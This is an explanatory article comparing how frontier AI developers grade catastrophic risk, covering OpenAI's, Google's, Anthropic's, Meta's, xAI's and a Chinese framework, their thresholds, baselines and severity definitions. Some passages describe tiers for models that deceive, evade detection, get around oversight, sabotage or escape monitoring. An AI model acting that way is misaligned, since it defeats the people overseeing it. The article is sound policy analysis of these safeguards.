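# Low, medium, high: graded ratings of catastrophic risk from frontier AI and how much they tell us

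## What is being graded when a model is rated low, medium or high?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Several companies that build such models test them for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network. They then rate each model on a scale of a few levels, with names like High and Critical. A higher level requires the company to tighten security, limit who may use the model, and sometimes halt development.

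Anthropic and OpenAI published policies of this kind in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. At a summit in South Korea that year, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Developers' scales differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists one developer that sorts systems into "low risk", "risk identified" and "high risk", and another whose scale runs up to Level 4. Most of the scales use capability thresholds, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A capability threshold describes an ability, and a model that has that ability is placed in a higher level.

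### OpenAI's first scale

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published on December 18, 2023, is the easiest example to learn from because its four levels had plain names: low, medium, high and critical. It covered only catastrophic risk, which OpenAI defined as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severely harm or kill many people.

OpenAI rated four categories of risk separately: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to gain resources, copy itself or do AI research with little human help. Abilities in different fields grow at different speeds, so OpenAI let a rise in any one category trigger its rules, without waiting for an overall rating of the model. Low meant roughly that a category was not yet a significant problem, and critical was the maximum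 level of concern. OpenAI called its thresholds for medium and above "speculative" and expected to revise them.

OpenAI planned to give each model two scores in each risk category. The first would rate the model before safeguards, which are measures such as refusals, monitoring, restricted access and security that lower the risk from a model without removing the underlying ability. To capture the worst known case, OpenAI would test versions it had specially trained for the misuse in question. Researchers call this elicitation, meaning an effort to bring out the most a model can do. The second score would come from running the same tests with the safeguards in place. The danger that remains is what risk managers call residual risk.

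OpenAI would deploy a model only if its score after safeguards was medium or below, and would develop it further only if that score was high or below. A model that scored high or critical before safeguards also needed security strong enough to prevent theft, because a thief can remove the safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea behind such policies, explains in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that anyone who has a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) may be able to undo its refusal training.

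OpenAI worked through an imaginary case in which a newly trained model scores high for persuasion. An internal Safety Advisory Group accepts the evidence, so the company may not deploy the model as it stands and must guard the weights against likely thieves, here foreign disinformation groups. Staff add safeguards and test again. If the score falls to medium and an outside audit confirms it, the company can deploy the model. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it. The released model is rated high before safeguards and medium after them, so a reader who sees either word has to ask which score it refers to.

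### What separated the levels in cybersecurity

The cybersecurity definitions are the most concrete of the four sets. An exploit is a working method of attacking a flaw in software. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. A hardened target is a well-defended one.

| Level | What the model can do | If it still scores here after safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Helps attackers only with jobs outside programming, such as translation or data analysis | OpenAI may deploy it |
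| Medium | Makes skilled operators much faster at key tasks, for example by saving more than half their time | OpenAI may deploy it |
| High | Finds high-value exploits against hardened targets and shows that they work, with no human help, or carries out such an operation from start to finish when given a detailed strategy | OpenAI may develop it further but not deploy it |
| Critical | Finds and builds working zero-day exploits of every severity across all software projects, with no human help, or devises and executes new attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | OpenAI may do neither |

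The criterion changes as the rating rises. Medium is based on uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than with a stated baseline of other tools. High is based on what the model can do with no person involved. Critical also covers a much wider range of targets and requires the model to do the planning.

That makes this an ordinal scale, which ranks the levels but doesn't measure the distances between them. The definitions don't establish whether the gap between low and medium is larger than the gap between high and critical, and it makes no sense to average a medium and a critical into a high. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thought the gap between high and critical was suspiciously small. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* (2023), he pointed out that OpenAI required a model to meet only one half of the definition of high, and that a model which met both would already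 be almost at critical. He wanted to lower the threshold for critical so that a model would reach it by breaking a substantial share of software rather than all of it.

### Capability is only part of risk

Every definition in that table describes an ability rather than a risk. Risk is usually expressed using two quantities, the probability of an event over a stated period and its severity, which is the amount of harm it would do, measured in units such as deaths or dollars. Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

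Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by its severity, and it is one of the standard meanings of "risk" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. As an invented example, a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills a million people has an expected harm of 100 deaths a year. So does a 1 in 10 chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand. A government might prepare very differently for these two dangers, which is a reason to know the probability and severity as well as their product.

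A risk threshold is a stated limit on the probability and size of harm. Other industries have them. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. They also observe that OpenAI used the term "risk thresholds" for limits defined entirely by what models can do. Under their definitions and the ones used here, those were capability thresholds.

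The difference matters because the same ability can be more or less dangerous depending on the circumstances. Suppose a model can find exploits in hardened systems. A catastrophic attack is more likely if anyone can download the weights than if a few dozen vetted security engineers use the model under close monitoring. Koessler and colleagues list other factors that affect the risk: how many people want to misuse the model, how competent and how willing they are, and how well society has prepared. The risk also depends on whether the safeguards hold up.

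Mowshowitz described how the capability definitions could miss a real increase in danger. A model might let many people with ordinary skills carry out high-value exploits, as long as they keep helping it. Because it needs that help, it would fall short of the high rating. He did not think it obvious that releasing such a model would be responsible.

OpenAI's second score awkwardly mixed the two ideas. In its sample scorecard, safeguards brought a model's persuasiveness down to that of a low-quality article, so tests would show the drop. But OpenAI also suggested that restricting a model to trusted parties might be enough to bring a high score down to medium. Restricting access doesn't change the model, so the same tests would give the same result, and the score could fall only if someone judged the risk to be lower. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), addressed the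 confusion by treating capabilities, risks and safeguards separately, and it notes that reducing risk does not generally require reducing capability.

In *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), Axios called the scorecard a "matrix approach", a term readers could misunderstand. Risk managers use "risk matrix" to mean a grid that combines a likelihood level and a severity level into one risk level. OpenAI's grid had risk categories down the side and the scores before and after safeguards across the top, with no row or column for likelihood.

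### Three tasks for one rating

A rating can trigger an action inside the company, inform people outside it, or let people compare models over time. Because these uses have different requirements, a scale that works well for one can fail for another.

A scale meant to trigger action needs a clear line where the company's duties change, but the number of levels on either side hardly matters. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could deploy models rated low or medium, so the line between those ratings triggered nothing. The company dropped both ratings in 2025 for roughly that reason. The scale still worked as well as a trigger, but outsiders lost a way to tell whether a released model was far below the deployment limit or just under it.

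Outsiders need the company to publish the rating and need to know what it means. In 2023 OpenAI promised regular reports to its advisory group, leadership and board, and Mowshowitz remarked that a commitment to publish them would have been even better. Developers now commonly give ratings in a system card, the testing and safety report they publish with a model. In 2025 OpenAI committed to disclosing the scope of its testing, the evaluations in each category and its reasons for deploying, which is much more useful than a label alone. Readers can learn from a High rating in cybersecurity what a model can do, but they would also need to know about access, attackers and safeguards to judge how likely it is to do harm.

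Ratings can be compared over time only if the definitions of the levels stay the same. In September 2026, OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time, announcing in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached that level in cybersecurity. The 2023 definition required exploits "across all software projects", but the 2025 definition requires them in many hardened, real-world critical systems, so Astra's rating doesn't show whether it would have been Critical under the original definition. The levels are also broad, so two models with the same rating can differ a great deal. For persuasion, Mowshowitz would have preferred a number, such as "a 2.6 on the persuasion scale".

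### Commitment or reassurance?

Supporters of these scales mostly have the first task in mind. Karnofsky describes the policies as if-then commitments: if a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place or delay the model. He reads OpenAI's high and critical levels as tripwires of this sort. People who expect dangerous models soon and people who doubt they will ever come can agree on such a promise, because it requires little of the developer until a model nears the threshold. Testers also know what to look for, and the company has a date to plan towards. Anthropic has said that its security and safety teams had to greatly expand hiring to prepare for its next level.

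Paul Christiano, another advocate, argues in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that even early policies reduce risk meaningfully, because they create urgency around protective measures and make a pause more likely if those measures are late. He does not think voluntary policies are a substitute for regulation. Aleksander Madry, then OpenAI's head of preparedness, told Axios that he hoped "everyone will do some form of this" and that the approach could be a model for regulation.

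For this to work, testers must be able to tell when a model has reached a level, and the company must keep its commitments. The level doesn't have to measure how large the danger is. Karnofsky acknowledges that whether a particular commitment is wise depends on the specifics of the risk, and in his example he simply assumes that the benefits outweigh the downsides.

Critics think a developer ought to establish that assumption. Siméon Campos, who has worked on AI standards, argued this in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, two months before OpenAI's framework appeared. His main target was Anthropic's policy, but the argument applies to any scale of this type. In risk management, as he describes it, developers first set the probability and severity of harm they will accept, then try to show that the actual risk is lower. Without the first step, nobody can explain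 why a model that passes the tests is safe enough. American nuclear regulators, by contrast, require reactor designs to keep the frequency of core damage to 1 in 10,000 per year. Campos thought that policies without such figures gave a "rosy and misleading picture" of the risks. He proposed that experts and forecasters estimate and publish, for a model at a given level, the yearly chance that a particular state steals it and the chance that someone then builds a bioweapon with it.

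Koessler and colleagues say that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, and they worry that hard limits would tempt companies to produce low numbers. Campos answers that nuclear engineers in the 1970s also faced rare, poorly understood events, and that they got better at estimating by doing it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) supports the critics' factual complaint: it gave the second version of OpenAI's framework 0% for stating its risk tolerance fully in numbers, as a probability and a severity.

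Koessler and colleagues take a position between the two camps. They propose that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions, because abilities are easier to test than risks. They also warn, as the critics tend not to, that a company may set its capability thresholds too low if it asks only whether an ability could cause mass harm and not how likely that harm is. It may then hold back a model that malicious actors could not have accessed anyway.

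## Which levels do AI developers use, and why have they changed them?

Developers that rely on capability thresholds disagree on how many they need. OpenAI had four levels in each risk category in 2023 and cut them to two in 2025. Google added a level in 2026. Anthropic began with numbered levels but no longer sets them for future models.

The table compares OpenAI's main policy, the Preparedness Framework, with OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Its last three rows describe documents from 2025: Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*; the *Risk Management Framework* of xAI, which makes the Grok models; and the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation.

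| Scale | Levels | What a level describes | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | High and Critical | High: an ability that makes an existing danger significantly worse. Critical: an ability that could create a new kind of danger | High: security during development and, in most categories, safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too |
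| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Tiers 1 to 3 | Abilities, from roughly what a search engine offers up to the Critical definitions | No fixed list of safeguards per tier. OpenAI reviews the tiers when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk |
| Google (April 2026) | One or two Critical Capability Levels per category, plus a Tracked Capability Level in two of the four | The abilities at which a model could contribute to severe harm (Critical) or to significant but lesser harm (Tracked) | Both: a review of the remaining risk before release. Critical: also a written safety argument and a recommended level of security |
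| Anthropic (July 2026) | Four thresholds without numbers | Abilities, and in one case also how much people rely on the model | Anthropic's own planned safeguards, listed beside stricter ones that it recommends to the whole industry |
| Meta (2025) | Moderate, high and critical | How much the model would help someone carry out a catastrophic scenario | Moderate: Meta may release it. High: no release. Critical: Meta stops development |
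| xAI (2025) | A pass mark on each test | The model's test score with safeguards on | xAI releases the model only if it passes |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI (2025) | Green, yellow and red zones | Where the risk stands relative to a warning line and a red line | Green: routine measures. Yellow: stronger safeguards and controlled use. Red: suspension |

The number of named levels is a poor guide to how finely a scale sorts models. OpenAI's two levels sort models into three groups, because a model can also fall below High, the lower level. Google's cybersecurity scale has a "level 1" but no level 2, so a model has either reached level 1 or not.

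### Why OpenAI dropped low and medium

OpenAI removed the two lower levels because they "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work", according to the change log of version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated April 15, 2025. The accompanying announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), tied each of the two remaining levels to specific commitments.

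OpenAI also changed what the remaining levels mean. In 2023 the levels marked increasing degrees of concern. High now means that a model significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical means that it could create an unprecedented kind of danger. In biology, for example, a High model can help a person with basic training make a known biological or chemical weapon. A Critical model can help an expert develop a new threat comparable to the most dangerous known agents, or can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human involvement.

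What OpenAI must do when it rates a model High depends on the category of risk. For AI self-improvement, a High rating requires only stronger security. For biology and chemistry, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. For cybersecurity, it must meet both of these requirements and also have safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model acting against its developer's intentions, before using the model on a large scale inside the company.

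Under Version 2, staff no longer score a model a second time with its safeguards in place. Instead, they write a Capabilities Report, which replaces the old scorecard, and a separate Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This change probably explains why Version 2 could drop the medium level, which had no real use except as the release limit for the second score.

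Since 2025, OpenAI has been able to release a model rated High and keep that rating, because the rating describes what the model could do without its safeguards. A reader who remembers the old limit could easily mistake such a release for a breach.

OpenAI changed its categories at the same time. It now rates a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do using older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework because it did not meet these criteria. It moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of research topics without levels, partly because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. It also split the old category of model autonomy into AI self-improvement, which has levels, and two research topics.

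### The unfinished top level

OpenAI defined the Critical level but set no standard for its safeguards. In all three categories, it said to halt further development until it had specified those safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, noted that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical abilities and expressed moderate concern about where the thresholds were set, especially in cybersecurity.

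OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical, but it seems not to have done so. Its September 1, 2026 announcement of Astra's Critical rating still linked to the April 2025 version.

Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had said that the company would "evolve" the framework. It cited a security incident involving Hugging Face (a platform for sharing AI models) and early evidence about Astra as the immediate causes. The underlying problem was that very capable models can be dangerous while their developer is still training and testing them. Most of version 2's requirements for the High level concern release, but OpenAI now wanted monitoring, security and evidence of good behaviour at every stage of training.

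OpenAI had already introduced some of this outside its two-level scale. It required its new monitoring during trial-and-error training and tests whenever a model "of Sol capability or higher" could use tools. This rule works as a capability threshold, but it matches neither High nor Critical. Sol is one of OpenAI's own models, and outsiders can apply the rule only if they know how capable Sol is.

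OpenAI does not appear to have published the promised rewrite. Its *Safety* news page lists no new Preparedness Framework among its items from October 7 to November 9, 2026. On November 18 the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers research, internal use and public release in turn. That may be part of the new approach, but it is organized by the stages of a model's life rather than by a scale of levels. The 2025 levels therefore still appear to be in force, with newer rules built around them.

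### Three tiers for the law

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published a second scale for legal purposes. The OpenAI governance framework serves as the safety framework required by California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. It also serves as a public summary of the framework required by the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Developers can voluntarily sign and follow the Code to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. OpenAI's announcement (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

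The Code's chapter on safety and security, which the European Commission published in July 2025, asks signatories to define "systemic risk tiers". Systemic risks are, roughly, large-scale dangers from the most capable models. Each tier must describe what a model can do, and developers may add the model's behavioural tendencies, estimates of risk or other measures. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The developer must also explain how it uses the tiers, with a safety margin, to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The Code does not fix the number of tiers or their names.

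OpenAI met this requirement largely by renumbering its existing levels. In cybersecurity, a High model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of important software flaws. Tier 2 has the same two alternatives in almost the same words, and adds that the help goes to small organisations. Tier 3 is the Critical definition with trivial changes. The biological definitions match even more closely. Tier 2 keeps the comparison with tools available in 2021, and Tier 3 copies both halves of Critical.

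Tier 1 in effect covers everything below High. In biology, it ranges from collecting published research to giving step-by-step guidance with specific parameters, and includes lowering barriers for experts. In cybersecurity, it covers both answering general questions and giving material technical help to people carrying out attacks by known methods. A year after dropping low and medium, OpenAI had a lower level again, broader than either had been. The Code alone doesn't explain this addition, because on a scale of just High and Critical, any model below Critical would still leave one tier unreached.

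The borrowed wording creates two difficulties. First, the governance framework counts much smaller disasters as severe harm than the Preparedness Framework does, yet it draws nearly the same lines between levels. Second, Astra meets the Critical definition in cybersecurity, so it has presumably reached Tier 3, the highest cyber tier on the May 2026 scale. OpenAI would need to define a fourth tier to satisfy the Code's rule that there be a tier the model has not reached.

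The tiers for loss of control have no close match in the older framework. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. A Tier 1 model completes complex tasks but falls well short of an expert's skill, and it deceives only in narrow situations where testers prompt it heavily. A Tier 2 model works roughly as well as an expert and can reliably evade several methods of detection. A Tier 3 model surpasses the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out its escape from human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

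Harmful manipulation has no tiers. OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework in 2025, but the subject has returned through the legal framework. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release deals with manipulation better than testing before release.

### Google's Tracked Capability Levels

Google built its framework around Critical Capability Levels. Its staff set each level by tracing the main routes by which a model could lead to severe harm, then working out the minimum set of abilities a model would need. The framework has one level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, one for cyberattack, one for harmful manipulation and two for AI research. A model reaches the first AI research level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the second when it can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at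 a comparable cost.

When a model reaches a Critical level for misuse, Google may release it only after an internal body has accepted the remaining risk with the help of a safety case, a structured argument that the danger is acceptably low. For the AI research levels, the same condition applies to high-risk uses inside the company. Google also recommends security levels for the model's weights, using a scale from the think tank RAND. These are slightly above level 2 for the misuse categories, level 3 for accelerating AI research and level 4 for automating it. Google accepts that level 4 protection may slow innovation considerably.

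Google's version 3.1, published on April 17, 2026, added Tracked Capability Levels below some of the Critical levels. These are separate from Google's existing early-warning system, which uses "alert thresholds" set slightly below the Critical levels in case a model reaches one before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff estimate how close it is to the Critical level and prepare a response. If they find that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, they may move the alert threshold instead.

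Google says the Tracked levels are for smaller harms, from dangers that are "significant but not severe". In the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear category, the Tracked and Critical levels both concern attackers with low to medium resources, but the Tracked level concerns smaller attacks. The previous revision helps explain why Google wanted the new levels. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened the Critical levels to pick out the threats that need the strictest treatment. This left more dangers below the Critical levels, and no level covered them before April 2026.

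The other Tracked level is closer to an early warning. It applies to a model that understands its own situation, and can get around basic oversight, well enough that Google cannot rule out the model seriously undermining human control. Google says the risks of misalignment may begin at this level and may become severe at the AI research levels. Reaching the Tracked level leads to periodic reviews, which also cover high-risk uses inside the company.

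Google attaches lighter duties to both Tracked levels. It requires a review of the remaining risk but no safety case, and it recommends no particular security level. Google still has no Tracked level for cyberattack or manipulation, although it says it may add more levels.

### What remains of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in September 2023. In the original policy, an ASL was both a class of model and the safeguards that such a model needed. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely blank, intending to fill them in as it learned more. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, says in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

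Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, in October 2024, reserved the term ASL for sets of safeguards and created separate capability thresholds, so that Anthropic could strengthen protection against one danger without moving a whole model up a class. In its revision history, Anthropic (2026) admitted some small lapses during the policy's first year, including a round of tests that finished three days late, and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility.

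In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy split the threshold for AI research in two and added one for help to state weapons programmes. Anthropic also withdrew its promise to define the tests for each new level by the time it had built models at the level below, explaining that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". This is a valid objection to any scale that covers several dangers at once, because a model may be much more capable in biology than in AI research, and a single number for both would be arbitrary.

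Two months later, Anthropic used ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. In the same month, version 2.2 excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand.

Version 3.0, in February 2026, was a complete rewrite. It kept the practice of matching abilities to safeguards, and now has four thresholds:

- help for people with basic technical training in making chemical or biological weapons already known
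- help for well-funded teams in making new ones
- AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage, making a later catastrophe much more likely
- AI that fully automates or dramatically speeds up research in fields that matter for international security

Anthropic also kept the ASL-3 protections, such as filters that scan users' inputs and the model's answers. It still uses the term ASL for current safeguards.

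Anthropic gave up ASLs for future models, along with its unconditional promise to match every threshold with sufficient protection. Each threshold now has two entries, one for what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and one for what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic expects to meet its industry standard for known weapons, but its plan for new weapons falls short of what it recommends. It recommends safeguards that even a well-funded team would be unlikely to defeat, with security at roughly RAND's level 4. Its own plan promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across more kinds of use, along with work on detecting and responding to such threats.

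The policy gives two main reasons. The first is a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic says this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. The second is that fixed lists of controls for future models had proved "overly rigid", so Anthropic prefers to state what a developer should be able to show about the risk.

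In a separate, more candid explanation, Anthropic (2026) said that thresholds set in advance had proved far more ambiguous than it expected and that governments had acted slowly. It also said that some of the higher requirements might be impossible for one company to meet, citing RAND's view that the strongest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to satisfy, but it said that this would have betrayed the purpose of the policy.

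Anyone can now compare the two entries, so Anthropic can fairly deny that it lowered its standards quietly. But under the new plans it commits only to what it considers achievable, whereas the old levels required what it considered sufficient. Anthropic still says it would delay a model that can automate AI research if it has a clear lead, or if every relevant competitor can make a strong case for safety and Anthropic cannot yet match them.

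Anthropic had revised its policy four more times by July 8, 2026. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, the power to request outside review of the periodic Risk Reports, which now carry much of the information that a level used to summarise. Version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for new weapons. The threshold for automated research changed in both April and July. Under the July version, it does not count if AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress stays constant or slows because other sources of progress are declining. Anthropic added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

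At all three companies, competitors' actions now affect what a level requires. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. It must say so publicly, find that doing so doesn't meaningfully raise overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. Google considers whether a model with the same abilities and weaker safeguards is already public. A High or Critical label therefore doesn't guarantee a fixed amount of protection.

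### Scenarios, test scores and coloured zones

Meta's 2025 framework rates a model by how much it would help someone carry out a catastrophic scenario. A moderate model gives no significant help. A high model gives significant help but not enough to make a scenario possible, and a critical model would make at least one otherwise impossible scenario possible. Meta said it would hold back a high model until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate. Meta therefore has a reason to keep moderate as its lowest level, since it marks when a model can be released, as medium did under OpenAI's first framework.

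In August 2025, xAI set some of its limits as test scores. It would release a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 requests for restricted information, such as help with biological weapons, and lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. These limits apply to a model with its safeguards on, whereas the High and Critical levels describe what a model could do without them.

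A score is much easier to check than a phrase like "meaningful assistance", but its usefulness depends on the test, and attackers may ask in ways the test doesn't cover. In 2024, Anthropic moved away from tests fixed in advance because they could miss new risks or indicate danger too early, and because its most accurate tests kept changing.

The Chinese framework has two lines for each danger: a yellow line that gives early warning and a red line that marks what the developer must not accept. These lines separate the green, yellow and red zones. The developer places a model in a zone based on its abilities, the setting in which people will use it and the possible source of the threat. The same model could therefore be green in one setting and yellow in another, which is not possible under OpenAI's capability levels.

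### Fewer levels or earlier ones?

OpenAI removed the low and medium levels because its work did not depend on them. Google added a level, but its Tracked levels require a review before release, so OpenAI's objection would not apply to them. The two decisions therefore conflict less than they seem to. Both companies also handle advance warning largely without named levels. Google uses alert thresholds, and OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding.

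One argument for having few levels is that each extra one takes work. Someone has to define it, design tests for it and decide borderline cases, which Anthropic found difficult even with the thresholds it already had. A level with no duties attached, such as medium, also puts no pressure on a company to prepare protections. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who developed the original idea with the evaluation group METR, describes such pressure as a central aim. A company that has called a model unsafe without certain protections will try hard to have them ready, because falling short would be embarrassing.

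The case for an earlier level is that safeguards and evidence take time. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of how much its models help with biological work, but found that more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 version, argues that a developer must track risks long before they become problems. That argument was made against dropping persuasion, but it applies equally to a scale whose lowest named level already calls for strong protection.

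Anthropic tried a level of this kind in 2024, when it turned its threshold for autonomous abilities into a "checkpoint" that led to more testing and faster preparation but not automatically to stricter safeguards. Its current policy suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research may be sensible too. A checkpoint seems the better kind of early level, because the developer has something to do when a model reaches it.

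For people outside the company, an internal alert threshold is a poor substitute for a named level. Under its framework, Google aims to tell governments when a model has reached a Critical level and poses a serious unmitigated risk to public safety. It makes no similar commitment about alert thresholds, so the public may learn that a model was approaching a Critical level only after the model has reached it.

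## Where are the lines between levels drawn?

### How large a disaster counts

OpenAI defines severe harm very differently in its two frameworks. The Preparedness Framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI says it set this bar high so that the worst dangers get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. The Frontier Governance Framework covers any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion of losses, in a single incident. OpenAI acknowledges in this legal framework that its two definitions of catastrophic risk may differ.

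The legal definition starts far lower, at 50 deaths and $1 billion, even if "thousands" means only 2,000 deaths and "hundreds of billions" only $200 billion. Yet OpenAI describes the upper levels for cybersecurity and biology in nearly the same words in both frameworks.

If OpenAI had set each line at the abilities that make a severe harm much more likely, the smaller figures should have led to lower lines, at least in some categories. A model that gives criminals real technical help with known methods of attack, which OpenAI puts in Tier 1, might well contribute to a single $1 billion loss long before any model could contribute to $200 billion of damage.

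One innocent explanation is that the same ability can lead to disasters of very different sizes. A novice who makes a known pathogen might kill sixty people or sixty thousand, so one description can fit both definitions. Another is that the $1 billion figure applies to a single incident, which makes it harder to reach than it looks. OpenAI mainly worries that a model rated High in cybersecurity would multiply the volume of existing attacks. A thousand attacks costing $200 million each would do $200 billion of damage without any one of them reaching $1 billion.

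Still, the matching words suggest that the severity figures had little effect on where the lines fall. They seem to matter more as a filter, since severity is one of the criteria a danger must meet before OpenAI gives it levels. A reader who learns that a model is High can't tell from either figure how large a disaster it could help to cause. The size may vary even within one category. OpenAI uses the same thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, although it considers biological threats potentially more severe and gives priority to testing for them.

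OpenAI rates a model High for AI self-improvement when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI chose this point because AI research may be starting to accelerate by then, and it wants its investments in safety research and security to be well advanced before the acceleration becomes dangerous. The line is therefore a deadline for preparation, and has even less to do with counting victims than the biological line, which marks a rise in the chance of an attack.

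### Compared with what?

Most of these thresholds depend on what a model adds, so a company has to choose a baseline situation to compare the model with. Marginal risk is the danger added to that baseline, and absolute risk is the total danger. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* calls marginal risk a generally sensible measure, partly because it is usually easier to estimate than absolute risk.

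OpenAI uses different baselines in different categories. In biology and chemistry, it compares access to the model with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before the public had chatbots like ChatGPT. For AI self-improvement, it compares the model with OpenAI's researchers in 2024. In cybersecurity, a model is rated High if it removes "existing bottlenecks", but OpenAI gives no date. If "existing" means existing when the model is assessed, an assessor could rate a stronger model below High because an earlier model had already removed the bottlenecks. OpenAI probably doesn't intend this, because it mentions 2021 as an example date in its rules for choosing categories.

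Other developers are no more consistent in their choice of baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that they compare models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* groups these baselines into pre-AI ones, which leave out modern AI systems, and post-AI ones, which include the most dangerous models already available. Developers' policies often don't make clear which kind they use.

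The choice can decide whether a model passes. Suppose an attacker using the tools of 2021 has a 0.1% chance of success, and each new model raises that chance by another 0.1 percentage points. A company will release a model only if it raises the chance by no more than 0.2 points.

| Best tools available | Chance of success | Rise over the previous model | Rise over 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.2% | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
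| Second model | 0.3% | 0.1 points | 0.2 points |
| Third model | 0.4% | 0.1 points | 0.3 points |
| Tenth model | 1.1% | 0.1 points | 1.0 points |

If the company compares each model with the one before, all ten pass easily and get the same rating, even though by the tenth an attacker is eleven times as likely to succeed as in 2021. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which the absolute risk grows across the industry without anyone detecting it. If the company compares each model with the 2021 baseline instead, the third model fails.

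A fixed baseline has problems too. Once the tenth model is on sale everywhere, an eleventh might give attackers nothing new. The company would still rate it as dangerous, and might hold it back without preventing any attacks. Testers will also find it harder every year to recreate the tools of 2021 for a comparison group. A fixed baseline is still better for a rating that people want to follow over time, while a current one is better for the narrower question of whether one more release adds to the risk.

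Koessler and colleagues say that, whichever baseline a company chooses, it should state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They are less sure whether the baseline should include models that competitors are expected to release. If it includes them, each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

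Safety rules in other fields sometimes use similar comparisons. Ziosi and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that a new system should bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. But a new train usually replaces an old one, while a new AI model is added to the models already in use, so the risks can accumulate.

### What OpenAI may do when a competitor is less careful

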